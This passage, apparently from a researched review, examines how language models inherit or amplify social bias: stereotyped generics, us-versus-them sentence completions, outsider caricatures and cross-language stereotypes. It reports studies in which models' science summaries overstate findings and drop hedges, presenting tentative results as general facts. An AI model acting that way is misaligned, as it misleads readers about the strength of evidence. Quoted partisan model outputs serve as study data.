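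The same team then tested 504 stereotypes on the base model Mistral 7B. The best fit was most often "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. For real groups, replacing the noun label with "people who are" changed the most common fit for negative stereotypes from "all" to "some". In a post-trained version of the model, "all" was the best fit less often for real groups, and "some" more often. But for negative claims about invented groups, such as "craguils are murderers", "all" was still often the best fit, even with the "people who are" wording.

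The researchers attribute the difference between negative and positive stereotypes to a human habit of overestimating how common dangerous traits are. But the difference could have other explanations, because they took the real negative stereotypes from a collection of offensive posts and generated the positive ones from groups' traditions, so the two sets probably differ in more than tone. The invented groups are more informative because no text links craguils to murder, so the model cannot have learned that association. It could still have learned from hostile writing that sentences ending in "are murderers" often begin with "all", in which case it would have inherited a sentence pattern that fits any group.

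Abassy and colleagues found no such special treatment of dangerous traits when they had twelve post-trained models rate the 84 generics from Ryu and colleagues' research and 732 natural ones. The models' ratings combined how common a property is with how distinctive it is, much as people's do, though less clearly. On the 64 sentences behind the formula, these two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings and between 3% and 42% in each model's. Like people, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but not characteristic of them. Every model also identified properties such as carrying malaria as striking, but none was noticeably more likely to accept a sentence because its property was striking.

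The biggest influence on acceptability was whether the model judged the sentence to be true. Abassy and colleagues confirmed this inside six smaller models by finding a direction in the internal vectors that corresponded to truth. When they moved sentences that a model considered less accurate to the position of more accurate ones along that direction, acceptability rose by up to 1.8 points on the seven-point scale in five of the six models.

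Several older studies found that people accept alarming generics on thin evidence. If they do, these models either never learned this tendency or lost it. However, a 2026 study by Hermans and colleagues casts some doubt on the tendency itself, because it detected an effect of danger only for properties of intermediate frequency. The conflict with the Mistral results may come from the method, since one team measured word probabilities and the other asked for ratings, or from the subject matter. Abassy and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to sentences about social groups, where a readiness to believe the worst would do the most harm.

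### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Summaries allow a direct test of copying because the source is in the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They called a conclusion generalised if it used a generic, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

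In one case, the abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among youths with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and presented a past result as a general fact.

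For 100 medical abstracts, the shares with a generalised conclusion were:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

An instruction not to introduce inaccuracies made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received it except Claude. At a temperature of 0, which makes the choice of words less random, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Human experts' summaries of the 100 articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

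The models may have learned a habit of generalising from their training text, though they clearly did not copy it from the text in front of them. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals must have had them. Llama 3.3 generalised at almost the same rate, 89%, on medical papers. It may have inherited the habit from the way most scientists write about other subjects and applied it to medicine.

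This cannot explain why the models differ so much. They were presumably all trained on much of the same scientific writing, yet their rates ranged from 19% to 89%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that post-training is responsible, because people who rate answers may favour confident, widely applicable ones. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, generalised less than most of the other new models. This is weak support, since the finished Claude models did about as well or better.

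Models also treat generics as applying more widely than people do. Peters and colleagues asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate research conclusions on five-point scales, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 fifty times each. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points above the laypeople's and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points above, so both models were further than laypeople from the scientists who write such sentences. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics a full point more credible than laypeople did.

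One of the conclusions was that autistic people have longer daily screen use than others. Wording like this makes summaries relevant to social bias, because if a model rewrites a cautious result about one sample of autistic children as a generic about autistic people, it produces a group generalisation that its source did not contain. Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* that models' argumentative essays were also more generic than people's.

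### Hedging, and how models lose it

A hedge weakens a claim. "Perhaps" expresses doubt, "in some cases" narrows the scope, and "this study suggests" ties the claim to its evidence. A hedged sentence can still generalise, as in "this study suggests that women prefer flexible hours".

People hedge at different rates, so a model has no single human rate to copy. The linguist Ken Hyland found more hedges in philosophy and marketing research articles than in physics and engineering ones. Robin Lakoff argued in 1975 that women hedge more than men, but later research supported this only in part. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Relying on the Unreliable*, which covers only English, that usage also differs greatly between languages and cultures.

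In a small comparison, Peters and colleagues asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among the people, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and only 6% chose the bare generic, the least popular option. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and in one answer it gave the reason that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek was closer to the people and chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time. These are stated preferences, and people do not always write as they recommend.

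Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, using 49 prompts. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Across the other prompts, most of which asked the models to express their confidence, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty and 14% a hedge. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

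They also traced when the balance shifted from hedges to expressions of certainty. The base models of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, as did a GPT-3 model that had also learned from example answers. Models that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. For GPT-3, the change therefore happened in that last stage.

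Zhou and colleagues then examined a public reward model, which scores answers in such training. They gave it questions about capital cities with answer openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human judgments used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The researchers conclude that the raters were biased against uncertainty.

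The bias in those judgments is quite small. Each judgment has one chosen and one rejected answer, so by these figures people chose hedged answers about 47% of the time and answers with expressions of certainty about 48% of the time. The reward model nevertheless scored hedges far below expressions of certainty, so it seems to have exaggerated a slight preference. However, it was given only the openings of answers here, and OpenAI and Meta used their own reward models for GPT-3 and Llama 2. The raters' dislike of hedges is therefore a plausible cause of the change, but may not be the only one.

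The 2025 and 2026 results are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalised more than the older ones, and ChatGPT-5 preferred plain statements. But neither study compared models before and after preference training. DeepSeek's choices also suggest that a heavily post-trained model can still prefer hedged statements.

Hedging is the clearest evidence here against the idea that models simply copy the text they are trained on. The base models had learned from human text to hedge more often than they expressed certainty, and later training, which included human ratings of answers, reversed this.

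Dropping a hedge also changes how readers interpret a claim. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, but on hedged statements only about 10% of the time. If a writer suggests that women may be less likely to negotiate and a chatbot repeats the claim without "may", readers will probably take a tentative suggestion about some women as an established fact about women in general.

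## Favouring "us" over "them"

The words people choose for an act depend partly on who did it. Imagine a football fan describing two players, Ana from the fan's own club and Carla from a rival club:

| | Helps a stranger with a suitcase | Pushes someone in a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, own club | "Ana is kind" | "Ana pushed someone" |
| Carla, rival club | "Carla carried a man's suitcase" | "Carla is aggressive" |

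Psychologists call this pattern linguistic intergroup bias. People tend to describe the good acts of their in-group, the group they belong to or speak for, in abstract terms and its bad acts in concrete terms. They do the reverse for an out-group, a group they treat as outsiders. An abstract word makes a single act sound like a lasting trait, as the noun "carrot-eater" does. Every sentence in the table could be true, so a filter for false or hateful text would probably miss the pattern.

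Listeners notice it, though. In four studies in *Inferring Identity From Language*, people were more likely to think a speaker belonged to the same group as the person described when the speaker's wording followed the first row of the table. A language model could learn the same pattern, because the side a writer is on helps predict the writer's next words.

A model could learn from text by many groups to favour "us" over "them" without favouring any one group. Suppose half the writers are Democrats and half are Republicans, and all of them praise their own party and attack the other. The word "Democrats" then appears in as much praise as criticism, as does "Republicans". But every writer uses "we" for their own side and "they" for the other, so "we" appears with praise and "they" with criticism.

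### Completing "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for a general favouring of "us" over "them" in 77 models. They measured whether sentences were positive or negative, not how abstract they were, so their results do not show whether models reproduce linguistic intergroup bias in the strict sense.

Each model wrote sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" until the researchers had about 1,000 usable ones of each kind. They threw out very short and repetitive sentences, usually 40% to 70% of the total. A separate program then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers called it in-group solidarity if "We are" sentences were more often positive, and out-group hostility if "They are" sentences were more often negative. They controlled for sentence length and variety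 of words.

Of the 77 models, 56 could continue the bare two-word openings. Across those 56, "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive, and "They are" sentences were 115% more likely to be negative. Only four models showed no solidarity, and only six showed no hostility.

These percentages refer to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Raising the odds by 93% gives 0.83, which corresponds to a chance of 45%. In this example, the share of positive sentences therefore rises by half and does not nearly double. Hu and colleagues used the same measure throughout:

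| Source of the sentences | "We" more likely positive | "They" more likely negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from four training corpora | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models, bare openings | 93% | 115% |
| Models in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |

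The human text came from collections of web pages and other writing that developers commonly use for pretraining. Solidarity did not differ significantly from the human average in 44 models, nor did hostility in 42. With 1,000 sentences of each kind per model, the test can miss moderate differences, so these models may not match the text exactly. The models' average hostility was higher than the text's, partly because nine models had unusually extreme results. The text contains the pattern, and many models show it at roughly the same strength. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

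Many chatbots cannot continue a two-word opening, so the researchers gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a new sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". Most of these models were less biased than the base models. But chatbots such as Llama 2 Chat received different prompts from their own base versions, which may account for part of the gap between them. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, switching prompts sometimes weakened the biases and in one case strengthened both.

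The conversations are a useful check because nobody had asked for sentences about "us" or "them". Hu and colleagues found 25,395 relevant sentences in two public collections of chats. The models again showed both biases, so the effect isn't just a product of strange prompts. But the users were much more hostile towards "them" than the models were, and some of the models' hostility may have come from the users' requests. For example, a chatbot that helps someone draft an angry letter will write "they are" in the way the user wants.

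### What partisan posts did to the models

To test whether text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned twelve small models, which means they continued the next-word training on a narrower body of text, in this case Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Both biases grew several times stronger. For example, the smallest GPT-2 model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America" in its Republican version and "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters" in its Democratic one.

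In-group solidarity is a comparison between "We are" and "They are" sentences, so it can increase even if the model doesn't write more positively about "us". After the fine-tuning, both kinds of sentence were positive less often, but the drop was larger for "They are" sentences. Training on the partisan posts mostly made the models' sentences more negative, especially those about "them".

The researchers then filtered the posts before fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on them. Deleting half of the positive "we" sentences, half of the negative "they" sentences, or half of both reduced the biases only slightly. Deleting all of both left the model no more biased than before any fine-tuning, with almost no in-group solidarity.

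This is much better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text and the bias changed with it. Removing specific sentences largely prevented the change. So training a model only to predict text, without human ratings, is enough to give it this kind of bias.

However, the model did not simply copy the proportions in the posts. Deleting half of the positive "we" sentences halves the odds that a "we" sentence in the posts is positive, so copying them should have produced a large drop. The model may have picked up the partisan tone from other sentences too. The filter and the final test also used different programs to judge sentiment, so the filter may have missed sentences that the test would count as positive.

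The experiment cannot show that the original bias came from the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on partisan posts trains a model on one style immediately before the test, while pretraining mixes many styles. Filtering out every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence also left posts with the reverse of the usual pattern, at least as classified by the program that filtered them. Training on these posts may have counteracted an existing bias, which is different from never teaching it. Settling the question would require changing the pretraining text and training again from the beginning, which Hu and colleagues considered too expensive.

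### Group loyalty or ordinary pronoun use

"We" and "they" don't always contrast one group with another. Companies and clubs write "we" when they introduce themselves, and they rarely mention their faults. GPT-2's "We are a group of talented young people" could come from such an introduction. "They" can refer to tyres or taxes as well as to people. A model that has learned that "we" often begins an advertisement and "they" often begins a complaint about a product will score as biased even if it has learned nothing about groups of people.

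The scoring is crude in other ways. It counted one model's sentence, "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience", as negative about the in-group, although most readers would find it polite.

Hu and colleagues got broadly similar results with ten other methods of judging sentiment, and controlling for the topic of the sentence barely changed the results. In the fine-tuning experiments, openings such as "We often" and "They believe" produced similar results to "We are" and "They are". The effect therefore does not depend on a particular verb or scoring method. But all the openings contain the same kinds of pronoun, so these checks do not distinguish loyalty from associations between those pronouns and the words that usually appear near them.

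Written Chinese offers a better test because it has two common words for "they", one for women and one for men or mixed groups. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave similar openings to ten Chinese models, and all ten favoured "we" over "they". In all five base models, the odds of a negative sentence were 10% to 30% higher after the feminine "they" than after the other one. The two words should have had the same effect if the models were only separating the speaker's group from everyone else. Four of the five post-trained models showed no significant difference between the two words.

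Writers use the feminine word for "they" only when everyone in the group is female. It accounted for 65 of the 1,570 sentences about "them" in the real Chinese conversations that the researchers also examined. It probably appears in a different mix of topics from the default word, and part of the "us versus them" score must come from such differences in topic. The published version of the study, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026), adds that the results depend on the measure. Post-training often narrowed the sentiment gap between "we" and "they", but the toxicity gap was more persistent.

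Liu and colleagues also named 240 social groups in openings such as "As old man, we are" and "As old man, they are", so that only the point of view changed. One model clearly favoured "we" for groups defined by gender, education or nationality. The difference was not significant for several other categories, and it was reversed for ethnic groups. Neither a simple bias towards whoever "we" are nor a fixed habit of using "we" in cheerful sentences would predict a reversal. The researchers suspect that safety training is responsible, but they don't make clear whether the model they tested had been through any.

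In the conversations, they found strong biases in the chatbot's sentences but little bias in the users', and concluded that chatbots amplify bias. This conclusion is the opposite of Hu and colleagues' result for hostility. But it rests on only 493 sentences by users, compared with 3,586 by the chatbot, so they could easily have missed a real bias among the users.

### Giving the model a side

A more direct way to test for group favouritism is to tell the model which group it belongs to. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Persona Setting Pitfall* and found that the assigned identity produced in-group favouritism and equally strong bias against the out-group. By default, the models favoured liberals over conservatives, and asking them to adopt a conservative perspective offset this. The results were similar for gender. Pronouns alone cannot explain why a model's preferences change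 with its assigned identity.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, combined assigned identities with the sentence test. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1, Gemma 2, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 complete "We are" and "They are" with no assigned identity, as a conservative and as a liberal. With no assigned identity, all five models showed in-group solidarity, and all except DeepSeek showed out-group hostility. Both political identities increased the overall bias. The conservative identity produced more hostility towards "them", and the liberal one more solidarity with "us".

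GPT-4.1 scored the sentences from 0 to 100, and its scores differed from people's by 12.6 points on average. It was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own sentences. Prama and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence that the models have minds. They define bias as text that people would plausibly interpret as hostility or solidarity if a person had written it.

They consider the political difference consistent with research on American voters. But a model could have learned to sound like a conservative by imitating either what conservatives write or what other people write about them. The second possibility matters to the inheritance explanation because a model could then acquire its picture of a group from text written mostly by outsiders.

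### Text by outsiders

Web pages rarely state the author's race, gender or disability. A phrase such as "the Asian person" usually appears in text about Asian people, and the author may well not be Asian. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that a model asked to speak as a member of a group will therefore often sound like an outsider imitating one.

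The researchers tested this with 3,200 American participants, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers told the models to speak "from the perspective of" someone with a given identity living in America. They then used six similarity measures to see which set of human answers the models' answers were closer to.

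One question was what it is like to have a certain identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, which had 48 comparisons per identity, the figures were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for white people. The six measures overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, but chance would produce very few such results.

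For example, when GPT-4 gave its opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Sighted people may imagine that blindness dominates all of a blind person's opinions, including those on immigration.

The result for white people may seem odd, because they wrote much of the English-language web. The researchers explain it by suggesting that white Americans seldom mention being white, since they treat it as the norm, so the people who write "white person" are often not white. The amount of text a group writes may matter less than how often its members name the group when they write about themselves.

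If this account is right, models should answer more like members of a group when the prompt includes a clue that often accompanies text those members wrote. Authors' names often appear beside their text, so Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members of the group, but still did not match them. Names made less difference for white men and women. This supports the explanation, but a name may also suggest a class, a region or an age, so it changes more than the likely author of the text.

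The effect is also limited. When participants and models judged whether messages were offensive, the models did not tend to side with outsiders, probably because identity made little difference to either group's answers.

### Imitations in the training text

People outside a group may also imitate its language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules. For instance, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. A classifier identified it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in the main corpora.

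Even these small figures are probably too high. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts from the C4 corpus. They found features of African American Language in fewer than half of them, however confident the classifier was. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

In the standard version of C4, they judged 51% of the texts with such features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to have no human author. Others came from forum users or from companies trying to sound fashionable, one of which urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". The sample favoured texts that the classifier was surest about, so the share in the whole corpus could be different. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out shared runs of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk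 at home.

The native speakers judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes. This figure deserves little weight, because they agreed with one another no more often than by chance. They agreed much more on which texts were likely written by native speakers.

Developers' choices make the shortage worse. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters that developers use to select suitable text, and 13 were more likely to discard African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. What a model learned from the filtered text would therefore reflect developers' choices as well as what people wrote.

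The study examined text, not models, so it supports only the first step of the inheritance explanation. Models show signs of a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 began most of its answers with "Oh, girl" when answering as a Black woman. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared questions in African American English with questions in standard English that contained random changes to the letters. Models were about as uncertain with the dialect as with the corrupted spelling, and they answered the dialect questions less accurately. Too little natural text in the training data would explain both the caricature and the poor understanding, but neither experiment changed the training text to test this.

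### Describing a group's members as all alike

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. If outsiders write much of the text about a group, a model could learn to describe the group's members as alike, even if no individual description is negative. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more similar to one another than its texts about white Americans. The difference in similarity between texts about women and texts about men was small. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites earlier research in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people included kung fu and its descriptions of Latina women often included the words "vibrant" and "curvaceous".

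Models also portray every group as less varied than it is. In Wang and colleagues' study, all four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Across a hundred attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible ratings for an answer. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, whereas real participants also pointed out that not all non-binary people use "they".

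Wang and colleagues say the models' answers vary less than people's because the training objective rewards the most likely output. That explanation is incomplete, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, including those of rarer answers. The experiment used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the way the software picked words should not have reduced the variety much either. Post-training is a plausible cause, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models. But a model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its later training data also gave less varied answers than people.

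Choosing words more randomly did not solve the problem. GPT-4's answers contained as many different words and phrases as people's only when the researchers raised its temperature to 1.4, at which point it wrote gibberish. Even then, the meanings of its answers were less varied than people's.

Language models may make some groups look more uniform than others because they are more certain of the next word when writing about those groups. A general lack of variety does not explain the difference between groups. Suppose a model chooses between two themes for each story, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one group and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Two random stories about the first group will share a theme 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for the second. *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (2025) tested this idea on six models. In GPT-4 Turbo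 and Llama 3.2, the choice of words was more predictable for marginalised groups, which may help explain the bias in those models. The pattern did not hold across the others, so it cannot be a general explanation.

The measurement may also create some of the difference. Lee and colleagues used a second language model to turn each text into a vector for comparison, and that model may have its own biases. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided this step by measuring how likely two of GPT-4's answers were to differ. In the example above, that probability would be 18% for the first group and 50% for the second. Measured this way, the bias varied greatly with the prompt. Language models may still portray some groups more uniformly in particular kinds of writing, such as the stories about kung fu, but a stable tendency inherited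 from outsiders' text should not depend so heavily on the prompt's wording.

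## Whether bias varies with the language and period of the text

If models get their biases from human writing, and writing reflects the culture that produced it, text from different countries and decades should produce different biases. Word embeddings make this fairly easy to test because researchers can train the same program on separate bodies of text and compare the results. Current chatbots are harder to test because each learned from many languages at once.

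### American English from 1910 to 1990

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared embeddings of American text from each decade with US census data. They scored each occupation by how much closer it lay to words for women than to words for men. In every decade, occupations with more women tended to lie closer to words for women, with a correlation of at least 0.35. When they compared a Google News embedding with employment figures from 2015, the correlation was 0.71.

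From the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more of these occupations, the occupations also moved closer, on average, to words for women. But in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men, which employment figures cannot explain.

Text also seems to follow stereotypes more closely than it follows employment. The Google News scores correlated at 0.81 with American crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is, and at 0.67 with the actual share of women in each. When Garg and colleagues removed what employment could predict from both the embedding scores and the ratings, the remainders still correlated at 0.81. Occupations that people rated as more female than employment predicted usually had more female embedding scores than predicted too. In their 2017 preprint, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues put the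 ratings and the employment figures into one regression, and only the ratings still predicted the embedding scores. Accurate reporting of who does which job therefore does not fully explain these associations.

The associations between adjectives and gender also changed, most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical", gradually became more associated with women after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive" by 1990.

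Word frequency may account for part of this last change. Van Loon and colleagues found that rare names tend to end up near negative words regardless of what people write about those who have them, and Asian surnames presumably became more common in American books as immigration grew. A second test is less open to this objection. In 1933, Princeton students rated which traits were typical of Chinese people, and other students did so again in 1969. Changes in those ratings explained 47% of the variation in how the same words moved in the embeddings. A general rise in the frequency of Chinese names would not easily explain why particular adjectives moved closer to them, though the test used at most fifteen words.

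### Gender in 25 languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared languages instead of decades. They took 656,636 people's results on the implicit association test for gender and careers, adjusted them for age and sex, and averaged them by country. They then measured how strongly each country's main language linked men with careers and women with family, using embeddings of Wikipedia and of film and television subtitles.

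| Text | Languages | Correlation with implicit associations | Correlation with stated associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25 | 0.48 | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Subtitles | 20 | 0.50 | −0.08 (not significant) |

The estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few languages. The 95% confidence interval for the Wikipedia result runs from 0.11 to 0.74, and Danish, Swedish and Norwegian are hardly three independent cases. The participants also took the test in English, whatever their native language. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this should have made differences between languages harder to find.

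They also ran a preregistered comparison of British and American English on 31 topics, such as tradition and progress. The country whose text had the stronger association tended to have participants with the stronger association too. The correlation between the difference in text and the difference in participants was 0.3.

The researchers tested whether language shapes attitudes or only reflects them by studying features of a language that change slowly. Writers have to use these features whatever their opinions. A Finnish article arguing that men make bad nurses still has to use a gender-neutral word for "nurse", and a Spanish article encouraging men to become nurses has to use a gendered one. If such features predict people's associations, it is harder to argue that language only records opinions. Grammatical gender itself made no significant difference, but speakers of languages with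 more pairs like "waiter" and "waitress" had stronger implicit associations, with a correlation of 0.57.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish a cause. A country's median age predicted its implicit associations slightly better, at 0.61, and that figure alone doesn't show that older populations cause bias. The result for grammatical gender is also in dispute. Research reported in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, found more gender prejudice in the text of languages with grammatical gender, even after controlling for measures of equality and development.

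### Do richer countries have more stereotyped text?

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, compared embeddings of text from more than 70 countries and found stronger stereotypes in text from more equal countries. The measure combined associations of men with careers, mathematics and science, and of women with family and the arts. It correlated at 0.54 with national income and at 0.67 with a standard index of individualism. In the American web text, nearly every career word was closer to words for men, whereas in the text from Bangladesh career words leaned very slightly towards women.

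Napp relates this to the "gender equality paradox", the finding that men and women differ more in personality, preferences and choice of occupation in richer countries. Text could then reflect real differences in what men and women do, stereotypes about them, or both. The measurement may also contribute, because the word lists are translations from an English-language test, and "corporation" and "executive" may represent working life better in the United States than in Bangladesh.

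If the pattern is real, a country's general level of inequality is a poor predictor of how stereotyped its text will be. A model trained on text from a more equal country could learn a stronger link between women and family than one trained on text from a less equal country.

### Text and unstated attitudes

*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, covering 55 topics such as rich and poor, dogs and cats, or love and money. It compares embeddings with the attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking Americans, who took implicit tests and also stated their preferences. Embeddings of current English correlated strongly with the implicit results but not with the stated preferences. The correlation with the implicit results persisted across 200 years of English books and in most of the 53 other languages tested.

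This result points to something that the languages have in common, and is not evidence that each language reflects its own speakers' attitudes. Lewis and Lupyan compared different populations on the same topic, whereas Charlesworth and Cunningham compared topics and used American attitudes throughout. Suppose that Hindi text favours "rich" over "poor" strongly and "dogs" over "cats" weakly, and that Americans do the same. Hindi text will then correlate with American attitudes, although few of those Americans can have read any Hindi. However, Charlesworth notes in a press release, *New research finds biases encoded in language across cultures and history*, that the correlation appeared in some languages and not in others.

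The same release describes the associations as those of "large AI language models like ChatGPT", but the study used word embeddings, so it does not show what a chatbot would say about dogs or the poor.

Bhatia and Walasek (2023) also found that text matches implicit attitudes better than stated ones, and their result was stronger. They combined representations learned from text with people's ratings of words, and this combination predicted implicit attitudes better than stated attitudes did. One explanation is that writing preserves what people associate with a topic, including associations they would reject if asked. A more mundane explanation is that the two methods are similar, since the implicit test typically has people sort words and an embedding records which words go together. The evidence for the difference is also sometimes weak. In Lewis and Lupyan's Wikipedia results, the gap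 between 0.48 and 0.34 is too small to mean much with 25 languages.

Whether implicit tests measure personal attitudes or knowledge of a culture, a model could learn from text a bias that most of the writers would sincerely deny.

### Text, attitudes and facts vary together

All these results are correlations. As women entered the professions, for example, opinions and books also changed, and any of these three changes could have influenced the others.

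*Are You What You Read?* reports that the language of British newspapers matched their readers' implicit attitudes to immigration. The papers may have influenced their readers, but people who already dislike immigration are also more likely to choose the *Daily Mail* over *The Guardian*.

Better evidence that text can shape associations comes from *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, which tested words that usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. These words made people quicker to judge other words and pictures as good or bad. The participants rated the words themselves as equally pleasant, so conscious opinion is an unlikely source of the effect. But the researchers did not control what the participants had read before, so this evidence is also indirect.

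An embedding is trained only on text, so any difference between the embeddings for 1910 and 1990 must come from the text, provided that the method was the same and word frequency didn't distort the result. The correlations don't show why the text differed. It may have described different facts, expressed different opinions, or come from different kinds of writer.

### Changing the language of the prompt

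Current chatbots are usually trained on text in dozens of languages, so researchers cannot compare one culture's model with another's, but they can ask the same model the same question in two languages.

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave OpenAI's GPT psychological questionnaires and tasks in Chinese and English. Its answers were more interdependent in Chinese than in English, putting more weight on relationships and the group and less on the individual. They were also more holistic, paying more attention to context and less to objects and categories in isolation. Psychologists have long reported similar differences between Chinese and American participants. ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same shift between languages.

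These are cultural tendencies rather than prejudices, but they show that the language of a prompt can change more than the wording of the answer. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also changes the stereotypes that models express. They asked 23 models for short stories in ten languages, specifying one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other models then extracted whatever else each story revealed about the character. With 79 possible attributes and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages.

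The measure of association is called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

The researchers counted an association between two attributes if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, meaning that the second attribute was at least twice as common among characters with the first as among all characters. A panel of 247 people in Britain then judged which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

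Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations across the ten languages combined. In a typical model, about half of these appeared in only one or two languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that they associated with developing countries.

The figure of one half probably exaggerates how local the stereotypes are. For each attribute, a model wrote only 36 stories per language, so the test must often have missed real associations. Suppose an association is equally strong in all ten languages and the test has a 20% chance of detecting it in each. The test would detect it in at least one language 89% of the time, and in 64% of those cases the association would seem confined to one or two languages.

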